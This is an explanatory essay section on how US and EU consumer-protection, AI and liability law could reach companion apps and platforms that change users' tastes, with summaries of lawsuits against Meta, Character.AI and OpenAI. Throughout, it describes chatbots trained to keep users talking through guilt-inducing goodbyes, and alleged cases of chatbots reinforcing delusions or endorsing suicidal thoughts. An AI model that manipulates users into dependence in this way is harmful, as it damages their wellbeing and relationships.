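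The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer-protection agency in the United States, can act against deceptive or unfair practices. Since 1994, the FTC Act has defined a practice as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

This is close to a cost-benefit test for harm that the price doesn't reflect. The second condition excludes most of the harm that customers foresee and the price therefore reflects, and the third weighs the remaining harm against the benefits. Suppose a companion app's guilt-inducing goodbyes cost the average user sleep worth $3 a month, which she couldn't have expected when she subscribed. The goodbyes don't benefit her, so they would probably fail the test if the FTC could prove that loss. The app's jokes wouldn't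 count as an offsetting benefit, because the company could offer them without the guilt-inducing goodbyes.

Unlike a corrective tax, the test leads to a ban, and it doesn't directly count the firm's profit as a benefit. In the earlier example of equal persuasion, the firm's gain offsets most of the 0.065 that consumers lose, judged by their old tastes, but the FTC would start from the full 0.065. If it instead judged purchases made after the persuasion by consumers' new tastes, it would find a gain of 0.055 and no injury. The statute doesn't specify which tastes to use.

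The unfairness test can protect people outside the transaction. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court ruled against a company whose website let people create cheques without proving that they owned the bank accounts. Fraudsters used the site to take money from people who had never dealt with the company. So the FTC can sometimes treat an externality as an unfair practice, though stolen money is much easier to prove than the loss of a friend's companionship.

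In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC narrowed the idea of injury. Injury usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety, and a small loss counts if enough people suffer it. Emotional harm is not ordinarily enough. The FTC also said it brings unfairness cases to stop sellers from creating or exploiting obstacles to free choice, not to second-guess what consumers choose.

A changed taste is difficult to challenge under consumer-protection law. If a user of a companion app has come to prefer it to her friends, she has lost little money and may not be ill. The company would say that she could delete the app at any time. The FTC would have to argue that her fondness for the app itself interferes with her free choice, which comes close to second-guessing her preferences.

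### Amazon Prime

In its largest case about dark patterns, the FTC accused Amazon in 2023 of enrolling people in Prime, its subscription service, without their consent and making it hard to leave. Cancelling involved four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, and Amazon employees called the process "Iliad", after Homer's long epic.

Amazon settled in September 2025, days after the trial began, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million people, or about $43 each. It also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel.

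A settlement doesn't bind other courts, but this one shows companies how expensive a dark pattern can be. It is less helpful for cases about changed tastes, because someone who signs up for Prime by mistake doesn't come to want it as a result, and the FTC can identify the injury from the charges on a credit card statement.

The penalty also depended on a narrower law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which requires companies that sell subscriptions online to disclose the terms, obtain informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The FTC can seek penalties when a company breaks this law, but it generally can't fine a company for a first violation of the unfairness rule alone. A company therefore risks a much larger penalty if its companion app hides the cancel button than if the button is easy to find but the app has trained its users not to want it.

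### The FTC and AI companions

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about chatbots that act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they develop their characters, and how they test for harm before and after release. The inquiry focused on children and teenagers.

The FTC used its power to study an industry, which doesn't require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law. Such studies can take years. An earlier one on social media and video streaming took almost four, from December 2020 to September 2024. But the questions are well chosen, because the answers could show whether a company rewards its chatbot for longer sessions and whether it knows what happens to the people who have them.

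The FTC would be most likely to win a case about a child. In 2022, it accused Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, of treating children and teenagers unfairly by leaving voice and text chat on by default, which exposed them to bullying and harassment by strangers. Epic agreed to turn chat off by default for young players. The case shows that a default setting can be an unfair practice, and that psychological harm can count when it is serious enough. The test would be much harder to meet in a case about an adult who gradually sees less of her friends.

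### Distorted decisions in EU law

The EU's main law in this area is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. Under its general test, a practice is unfair if it falls short of the care expected of an honest professional and is likely to materially distort consumers' economic behaviour. A practice distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and so causes them to make a decision about a product that they would not otherwise have made. The directive also bans misleading practices and aggressive practices, meaning those that use harassment, coercion or undue influence.

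The user's choice to skip a dinner and pay for the companion meets half of this definition, because she would once have chosen differently. The definition also requires that her ability to make an informed decision be impaired, and it may not be if she knows what the app and the dinner are like and simply prefers the app. The directive's preamble also protects ordinary marketing that affects how people see a product without impairing this ability, so a firm can lawfully spend years making people fonder of its brand.

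If the app kept her using it by falsely claiming that it would suffer without her, a regulator could object to the deception. The regulator could also object if the app pressured her just after she said she was lonely. In both cases, the regulator would judge how the company influenced her, without having to decide whether her new taste was bad for her.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It doesn't apply to practices that the unfair-practices directive or EU data-protection law already covers. It covers only services that share users' content with the public, so a private conversation with an AI companion would normally fall outside it.

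The largest platforms have a separate duty to assess and reduce risks to society. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* that the Commission criticised TikTok's recommender system as harmful shortly before it proposed the new act. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue that neither the scope nor the enforcement of the Digital Services Act is enough to prevent harmful design. They blame business models that depend on engagement, which give companies a reason to replace each banned trick with a new one.

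### Manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act deals with manipulation more directly. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour, or aims to, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm can fall on someone other than the person manipulated, so harm to a child who loses a parent's attention could count. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

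A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Under guidelines that the Commission published in 2025, a chatbot can fall under the ban on manipulation even if nobody meant it to be manipulative. This can happen if it learned manipulative techniques during training, for instance because they earned good ratings. The maker of the companion app therefore couldn't defend itself just by pointing out that no employee wrote the guilt-inducing goodbyes.

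While the Act was still a draft, Matija Franklin, Philip Moreira Tomei and Rebecca Gorman argued in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) that it should mention preferences as well as behaviour. Behaviour and preferences influence each other, and a system can change a preference now that affects behaviour only much later. A law that covers only behaviour can fail to apply when the preference changes.

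Suppose that in the spring the app uses a technique that makes a user fonder of it, but she still sees her friends as often as before. In the autumn, her friends move their weekly dinner to an inconvenient evening, and she stops going. An inspector who checked her behaviour in the spring would find no harm to her friendships. By the time the harm showed up in the autumn, the company might have retrained the app and removed the technique.

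The final Act still refers to behaviour. It sets no time limit between the technique and the decision, and its preamble mentions harms that build up over time, so a regulator could in principle connect a technique used in the spring to a decision made in the autumn. Proving the connection would require a kind of long experiment that researchers haven't yet run. The regulator would also have to show that the app impaired the user's ability to make an informed decision, although in the autumn she may have known all the facts about the dinner and the app.

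The 2023 paper partly answers this second problem by proposing that a decision should count as informed only if the person also understands how the AI is influencing them. By that definition, a user who doesn't know the company trained the app to hold her attention isn't fully informed, however much she knows about her friends.

Adding preferences to the ban wouldn't outlaw every product that changes tastes. A streaming service that secretly added Bach to its playlists might be using a covert technique, but it would do no significant harm. For the companion app, the regulator would have to decide whether a woman who is content with her new evenings has been harmed, which would reopen the dispute over whether to judge by her old tastes or her new ones.

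### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) is a proposal that the European Parliament and member states' governments can still change or reject. In it, the Commission explains that the 2005 directive predates the attention economy, influencer marketing and personalisation. The act would replace the directive but keep the substance of its rules, including the general test. It would apply directly in all 27 member states, 12 months after entering into force.

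Article 10 would forbid any trader to run an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or to materially distort their economic behaviour in some other way. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that this would close the gap in Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, because Article 10 covers every trader with an online interface. A companion app would be covered even though its conversations are private. The reference to other ways of distorting economic behaviour suggests that Article 10, too, would forbid manipulation because of its effect on behaviour, rather than because it changes what people want.

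The act would also ban ten dark patterns in all circumstances. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision among them. *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* (Dolejš) adds presenting refusal as the wrong choice. Depending on the exact wording, these bans might cover a chatbot that answers each goodbye with another plea to stay. A regulator wouldn't have to show that a listed practice had distorted anyone's decision, and the Commission could add new practices to the list without a new law.

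The new act also makes clear, in Article 3(3), that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision" (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). The Commission already interprets the old directive this way, but the act would write that interpretation into law. A free feed that deceives people into scrolling for another hour could then break the law even if they never buy anything.

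The proposal also broadens the definition of a vulnerable consumer. The directive refers to infirmity, age and credulity, and the new text adds any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a consumer's judgment. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, stresses that such circumstances can be as ordinary as exhaustion or loneliness. Many users of companion apps are lonely, but a court might not consider everyday loneliness grave enough.

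According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. The proposal itself bans profile-based advertising only when it targets minors or uses sensitive data, such as health information. It would therefore still allow much of the targeted persuasion that, in Dai and Koh's model, makes consumers worse off whether judged by their old tastes or their new ones.

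The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases. At present it can only coordinate such cases, not enforce the rules itself (Xinhua, *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers*, 2026). The fine could be large, but it has no fixed relation to the harm. Suppose an illegal feature raises a company's turnover from €100 million to €110 million at almost no cost. The maximum fine would be €6.6 million, so a company fined only once would keep about €3.4 million of the gain. Deterrence would depend on refunds, repeated fines and an order to remove the feature.

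### An off switch for addictive features

The term "addictive design" had never appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text before autumn 2026, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). It now appears in two proposals, the Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act, which would ban addictive features for children.

Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act would require companies to give adults an off switch for features that the company designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably have foreseen would do so (summarised in Stanciuc 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). Domínguez de Olazábal lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions as examples. The Commission could add other features later. Article 29 would ban conduct that undermines these rules, such as burying the switch in a menu.

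An off switch mainly helps people who want to use a product less but struggle to. Allcott and colleagues found that a limit-setting tool reduced phone use, but they gave it to people directly, and fewer people might use a switch they had to find themselves. A switch is also a weak commitment if the user can reverse it in a second when she feels lonely.

For autoplay, the switch only stops videos from starting by themselves. A companion app is harder, because if training has made every reply a little more likely to keep the user talking, there is no separate feature to turn off. The company could offer a second version of the chatbot that wasn't trained on session length. Kirk and colleagues adjusted one language model to five levels of warmth, so a switch, or even a setting with several levels, seems technically possible. But the proposal would have to make clear that "certain AI interactions"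 include the style of a conversation, not just features such as notifications from the chatbot.

### Why not off by default?

The Commission considered requiring companies to turn off attention-maximising features by default for everyone. It rejected this in its impact assessment, partly because it could disrupt business models and make products less pleasant to use, according to Domínguez de Olazábal. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave another reason when she presented the proposal. She said addictive design can harm adults too, but many adults like features such as streaks, which count the days in a row they have exercised or studied a language. She wants the switch for these features to be "very visible", as Ströbele Romero reports.

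Critics in the European Parliament think this puts too much of the burden on users. Katarina Barley, a Social Democrat, wants the features off by default. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the act for the Greens, fears that the switches will become another "stupid cookie banner", a list of features that people have to accept or reject whenever they open an app. She also says technology companies lobbied for this approach. Domínguez de Olazábal worries that a company could defend a manipulative feature by arguing that users can turn it off.

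She also cites the Commission's public consultation, in which 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. This is weak evidence of public opinion because the figure excludes everyone who opposed action, and people with strong views are more likely to answer consultations.

Many people keep the setting they are given. Madrian and Shea found in *The Power of Suggestion* (2001) that 86% of new employees at an American company took part in its pension plan when enrolled automatically, compared with 49% of similar employees who had to sign up. This inertia is the usual explanation of why defaults matter, and it applies to addictive features too. But when a product changes tastes, the default would matter even if everyone made an active choice.

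Suppose 100 people join a companion app that sends good-night messages, and only 40 of them want the messages at first. If the messages are off by default, those 40 turn them on, so the result reflects the tastes people had when they joined. If the messages are on by default, everyone receives them for a few months, and 30 of the 60 who hadn't wanted them grow fond of them. The other 30 turn them off, so 70 people keep the messages, a result that reflects their tastes after months of use.

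The Commission's argument that many adults like streaks is therefore weaker than it seems. Some people wanted a streak before they had one, to make themselves study, but others may like theirs because they have had it for 400 days. The Commission could distinguish the two groups by offering new users a choice and checking how many opt in. If streaks were off by default, with a single clear offer to turn them on, the language learner could still have hers.

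Asking users to choose on their first visit, as cookie banners do, gets their decision before the features have had time to change their tastes. But new users know least about what the features will do to them. They might do better to choose twice, once at the start and again after a few weeks with the features off.

Business groups object to the proposal for other reasons. A technology trade association complains that much of the act duplicates existing law, according to Peters' *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (2026). Retailers want lawmakers to focus on enforcement and real gaps in the law, and to avoid new burdens on companies that already comply, according to EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but replies that it has spread anyway. Regulators have had to prove unfairness case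 by case, and a list of banned practices would spare them much of that work. The complaint about overlap is weaker for Article 17, because the old directive has no equivalent rule for features that are addictive but not deceptive.

### Where the €13.7 billion comes from

The Commission expects its proposals to save EU consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, according to EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026). That estimate is for the whole package, which includes the new enforcement powers and covers hidden fees, subscription traps and fake scarcity as well as addictive design. The estimate also includes the value of lost time, as Domínguez de Olazábal notes.

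Counting lost time is an important change from the Commission's 2024 review of consumer law, which estimated that online problems cost consumers at least €7.9 billion a year but counted only financial losses, not time or mental harm. The €7.9 billion is an estimate of existing harm, so it isn't directly comparable with the €13.7 billion that the new rules might prevent.

The Commission's figure of €13.7 billion comes to about €30 for each of the EU's 450 million consumers. Even if all of it were lost time, valued at €10 an hour, that would be three hours a year, or 30 seconds a day. Allcott and colleagues attributed roughly 45 minutes of overuse a day among their American participants to self-control problems. Those participants may have used their phones more than the average European does, but the gap is so wide that the Commission's figure can include only a small part of this kind of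 overuse.

Valuing lost time also requires deciding which time is lost. Nobody wants to spend an hour trying to cancel a subscription, so that time is clearly lost. But an hour with a companion app is lost only if the user would rather have done something else, and once her tastes have changed, she may say she wouldn't. So a regulator couldn't use the €13.7 billion to set a tax on preference change or as evidence of its cost.

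### Shopping agents

The proposal also covers software that can make contracts for a consumer without human intervention, such as an AI agent that books hotels. Under Article 26, as described in Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), consumers first using such an agent would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only some (those above a certain price, for example) or none. They could change this setting at any time.

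A stricter rule would apply if the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract or has another conflict of interest. The agent would have to disclose the conflict and get the consumer's confirmation, whatever setting the consumer had chosen. An agent funded by subscriptions could book a hotel by itself, while one that earns commissions would have to ask first. This would make commissions less attractive to providers, because customers who don't want to be interrupted would have a reason to pick an agent without conflicts.

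The confirmation may not protect people much. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, most people who had kept a book still kept it after learning that the chatbot had been promoting it. A traveller who has just read an attractive description of an expensive hotel may well press "confirm". The rule also applies to each contract separately. If an agent gradually gives its user a taste for expensive hotels, she will happily confirm each booking, and the agent will comply with Article 26 every time.

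Article 26 doesn't cover financial services, where a single conflicted recommendation could cost a consumer more than years of hotel bookings. It also seems to exclude assistants that recommend products but can't buy them, though these would still be subject to the general rules on hidden advertising.

### Which rules reach changed tastes?

The table shows how far each rule could reach if a company changed what its users want.

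| Rule | What it targets | Could it reach a changed taste? |
|---|---|---|
| FTC unfairness test | Substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid | Yes, if the change damages people's health or finances and they couldn't have seen it coming |
| American subscription law, as in the Amazon case | Charges without consent and difficult cancellation | No |
| EU unfair-practices directive, and Article 10 of the proposed act | Deception, pressure and manipulation that distort decisions | Only through the methods that produced the taste |
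| Article 5 of the AI Act | Manipulative techniques that cause significant harm | Yes, if a regulator can trace a harmful decision back to the technique and show that the decision wasn't informed |
| Article 17 of the proposed act | Features that encourage compulsive use | Yes, if people turn the feature off before it changes them |
| Article 26 of the proposed act | Purchases without confirmation and hidden payments | No, because users confirm purchases with whatever tastes they have |

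Article 17 is the only one of these rules that could apply to an addictive feature without proof of deception, an impaired decision or an injury. A regulator would need to show only the feature's purpose or what the company could have foreseen, and the company's own experiments could provide the evidence. But the rule concerns compulsive or excessive use, and a change of taste needn't lead to either. A user who calmly prefers an hour with the app to an hour with her friends may not be using it compulsively or excessively, so Article 17 might not cover whatever gave her that preference.

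## Can liability make firms bear the cost?

Liability can make firms pay when their products cause illness or death, but not easily when they change someone's tastes, because a user who is content with her new tastes has no injury to sue over. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young user. But *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court records published by an app maker, reports that no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by late October.

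### A price set after the harm

A corrective tax charges a firm for harm in advance, at a rate the government sets. Liability charges the firm afterwards, through damages that courts award to people who sue. A firm that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has the same reason to prevent that harm under either system.

Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while nobody was aboard, Judge Learned Hand proposed that an owner is negligent if

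B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the loss the accident would cause. Suppose the companion app's guilt-inducing goodbyes keep users up late and cost each of them $40 in lost work. The harm is certain, so P is 1. If retraining the app to drop the goodbyes would cost $15 per user, a court applying the formula would find the company negligent. If retraining would cost $60 per user, the company would owe nothing and users would bear the $40.

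Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Suppose the retrained app still does $5 of harm per user that no precaution could prevent. A careful company would owe nothing for this under negligence, but under strict liability it would have to pay, so it would raise its price, and people who barely thought the app worth the old price would cancel. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) points out that customers who know about the remaining harm take it into account even under negligence. The choice between the rules therefore matters most when customers don't know about the harm or when it falls on strangers.

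Neither rule works properly if most injured people never recover anything. Suppose the app has 1,000 users, so the goodbyes do $40,000 of harm, but only 5% of users win damages. If each of those 50 people gets $40, the company pays $2,000 and has no reason to spend $15,000 on retraining. For the company to face the full cost, each successful claim has to bring

$40 ÷ 0.05 = $800

which is 20 times the harm. Fifty such payments come to $40,000.

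Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell recommended this multiplier in *Punitive Damages* (1998). American courts would be reluctant to apply it here, because the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If they were nine times the compensation, each winner would get $400 in total and the company would pay $20,000. The company would then retrain if that cost $15,000, but if it cost $25,000, the company would keep the goodbyes even though they do $40,000 of harm. The Court did say that higher ratios might be allowed when the compensation is small.

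Even 5% may be too high, since hardly anyone sues over $40. A class action could combine the claims, but many companies' terms of service require each customer to arbitrate alone, and the Supreme Court has generally upheld such terms. A court also needs to know what share of injured people recover before it can set the multiplier. If the share were actually 10%, damages of $800 per person would make the company pay twice the harm.

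### When does liability work better than regulation?

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identifies four considerations for choosing between the two. Liability has the advantage when firms know more than regulators about the risks of their products, as AI companies do, since they can run experiments on millions of users. Liability can also be cheaper to administer, because courts act only after harm occurs, whereas a regulator has to supervise careful firms as well as careless ones.

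Regulation has the advantage over liability when firms couldn't pay for all the harm they might do. Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, citing legal and operational problems (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). It planned to sell some assets to Disney for $20 million (KFBK News Radio, *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million*, 2026). If a company worth $20 million chose a design with a one in ten chance of doing $500 million of harm, the expected harm would be $50 million, but the company's expected loss would be only $2 million.

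Regulation is also better than liability when firms are unlikely to be sued because the harm is spread thinly, appears years later or is hard to trace. All three apply to changes of taste. Shavell concluded that governments should often use both, with regulation setting a minimum standard and liability giving firms a reason to reduce risks that the regulator doesn't know about.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

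Someone who sues the maker of a companion app generally has to show that the design was defective or careless, that it caused her injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury.

To show that a design was defective, plaintiffs usually describe a safer alternative the company could reasonably have used. They should be able to do this for the companion app, since the company could have offered a version not trained on session length. Kirk and colleagues showed that researchers can make the same language model more or less relationship-seeking.

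Causation is harder to prove. In most civil cases, a plaintiff has to show that the product more likely than not caused her injury, and statistics alone often can't show this. Suppose 10 in 1,000 people become depressed in a year without the app and 15 in 1,000 with it. The app caused a third of the users' cases, but each depressed user probably would have become depressed anyway. If statistics were the only evidence, all 15 would lose and the company would pay nothing. If 25 in 1,000 became depressed with the app, the app would have caused 60% of the cases, so all 25 could win and the company would pay for 10 cases it didn't cause. Courts could avoid both errors by awarding each depressed user a share of her loss equal to the probability that the app caused it, but they rarely do.

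A lawsuit over a changed taste fails mainly because there is no injury. A user who would now rather talk to the app than see her friends isn't ill and hasn't lost money, and if she is content she won't sue. If she later regrets the change, she still has to show a harm such as depression or lost earnings. The change of taste can help explain how the app's design led to depression, but courts would compensate only the depression.

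Her friends have no claim either. American courts often let people seek damages for lost companionship when someone wrongfully injures their spouse, but the claim requires an injury and doesn't extend to friends.

One old tort, "alienation of affections", does concern a change of preference. In a few US states, including North Carolina and Mississippi, a person can sue someone for destroying their spouse's love for them. This treats the change as an externality, because the damages go to the abandoned spouse and not to the person whose feelings changed. Most states abolished the tort, partly because people used it for blackmail. In North Carolina, it couldn't be used against a company that makes an AI companion, because since 2009 only human beings can be sued for it.

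### The social media verdicts

The plaintiff in the Los Angeles case was a 20-year-old woman, identified in court as K.G.M., who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. She argued that the companies had negligently designed features such as endless feeds and autoplay, that they had failed to warn users, and that her mental health had suffered. She had also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial.

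The jury found both remaining companies negligent on 25 March 2026, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta liable for $4.2 million and YouTube for $1.8 million. A judge refused to overturn the verdict on 9 June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta and then YouTube appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), so the verdict may still be overturned.

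Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, or about $4.2 million every 11 minutes. The verdict matters more as a guide to what other claims might be worth, which is the purpose of a bellwether, or test trial. If 1,000 similar plaintiffs won as much, their awards would total $6 billion. The total award in this case was twice the compensation, so by Polinsky and Shavell's formula it would have been the right size if half of the people harmed this way recovered damages.

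Jury selection in a second Los Angeles test trial, against Meta and Snap, began in October. Meta settled before selection finished, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*.

New Mexico sued Meta under its consumer protection law. On 24 March, the day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury found that Meta had misled people about the safety of Instagram and Facebook, and had put young users at risk of sexual exploitation and damage to their mental health. It ordered the company to pay $375 million, according to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026). The law sets civil penalties of up to $5,000 per violation, so the total depends on the number of violations and not directly on the harm. PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026)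 reported that the state won a separate $25 billion penalty in October over Facebook's privacy claims.

A later order in the child safety case is closer to a charge for an externality. In August, a judge ruled that Meta was a public nuisance and had to contribute to state programmes (Moon, 2026, *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*). Meta has to pay $567 million for treatment and prevention (ABC News, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court*). A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares, such as the right to clean air, so the state didn't have to show which feature harmed which teenager. Nuisance rulings can be overturned on appeal, though. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson over opioids because it thought the state had applied the idea of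 a nuisance too broadly.

The largest sum came from Meta, which agreed in August to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, a week into a federal trial in Oakland (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). That is about a month of the company's revenue. Meta also agreed to limit how long children can use Instagram and Facebook each day, stop push notifications during school hours and restrict features such as "like" counts.

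These changes resemble regulation but apply to only one company. In its announcement, Meta (2026) called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, pointing out that teenagers move between dozens of apps a day. This fits Ichihashi and Kim's model, in which a company that restrains itself can lose users' time to rivals that don't.

### The chatbot cases

The most important ruling so far came in a case against Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024, alleging that the app had caused the death of her 14-year-old son. According to Moen, Judge Anne Conway dismissed one claim in May 2025 but allowed claims for product liability, negligence and wrongful death to go ahead. She did not decide whether the defendants were liable.

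They were never tested at trial. Garcia and the defendants agreed in principle to settle in January 2026, and she withdrew the case for good on 15 October. Families in three other suits did the same that month. One filing describes a "global settlement" with numerous claimants. The court records don't include its terms, so other companies can't use them to estimate what such a death might cost. Because of the settlement, the public also knows little about how the company trained the chatbot.

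OpenAI faces more suits, twelve of which a California court joined into one proceeding in February 2026. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and contributed to users' psychological decline, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The cases arise from GPT-4o, an older model, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. MLex separately reports that claims by the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, include defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death.

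Some of the people harmed never used the product. Relatives of Suzanne Adams say that before her son killed her and himself, ChatGPT confirmed his false belief that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In another case, a widow says that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the Florida State University shooting in which her husband died. OpenAI answers that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If the allegations are true, these harms are textbook externalities, but they involve delusion or help with a crime rather than a change of taste.

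State governments have sued too. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, and is asking a court to declare ChatGPT a public nuisance (Tom's Hardware, *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*). In late September, it asked for an order to halt development of the company's models (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). Such an order would go much further than the damages example, where the company only had to drop one feature.

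Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also cite its models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company tries to manipulate users and make them dependent. This is the closest any of the suits comes to alleging preference change, but the examples of harm are mostly physical, such as suicide, violence and harm from dangerous medical advice.

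| Case | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Garcia and three other families against Character Technologies | Settled and permanently dismissed in October |
| Twelve coordinated suits against OpenAI in California | Pending, with more suits expected to join |
| Federal suit over the killing of Suzanne Adams | Allowed to continue in April |
| Suit over the Florida State University shooting | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss it |
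| Florida's suit against OpenAI | Back in state court since September, according to Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* |
| Suits by eight other states | Filed on 14 October |
| Texas's suit, which calls ChatGPT addictive to children | Filed in October |

### Immunity for other people's content

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops American courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a lie about a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not Meta.

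Plaintiffs try to avoid this defence by suing over design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed a suit over a Snapchat filter that showed users' speed. Parents said the filter had encouraged their sons to drive at over 100 miles an hour before a fatal crash. Snap had made the filter itself, so the claim didn't depend on anybody's posts.

Liability is harder to apply to feeds, because part of their design is choosing which posts to show. In 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who later presided over the Oakland trial, ruled that Section 230 blocked claims about endless feeds and about algorithms that promote addictive use. She allowed claims about weak parental controls and the lack of tools for limiting one's own time. Under that ruling, users could not sue over the algorithm that is most likely to change what they enjoy watching.

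Another federal appeals court took a different view in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), after a ten-year-old girl died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. The court ruled that the recommendations were TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 didn't protect them. The same reasoning helps a company argue that the First Amendment protects its recommendations.

Section 230 should protect chatbot companies less than companies that run feeds, because a chatbot company's own model writes the replies. The law protects a company only for information from "another" provider, which excludes information the company helped create. It would be hard for a company to argue that its companion chatbot merely rearranges what users and websites supplied when the chatbot generates its own reasons why the user shouldn't leave. According to Moen, Character Technologies mainly argued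 in the Garcia case that its chatbot's output was protected speech and that its app wasn't a product.

### Is a chatbot's output speech?

American courts have long refused to treat ideas as defective products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide what to eat, and both needed liver transplants. The court ruled that the publisher wasn't liable, because product liability covers the physical book, not the ideas in it. If publishers had to pay for every dangerous mistake, they might avoid useful subjects.

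Conway similarly treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app, such as the lack of age verification, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The case settled before she could hear all the evidence and decide that question. Her ruling doesn't bind other courts.

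The distinction is easy to apply to age verification but not to a companion's personality. If the company trains the app to lengthen sessions, the training changes what the app says, such as by making it reply sadly when the user says good night. Garcia would argue that the training target is part of the design, as a speed filter is. The company would reply that a court can't penalise the target without penalising what the chatbot says.

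In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. But it didn't decide whether this also applies to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. A company that trains a system purely to lengthen sessions may have trouble showing that it is expressing anything.

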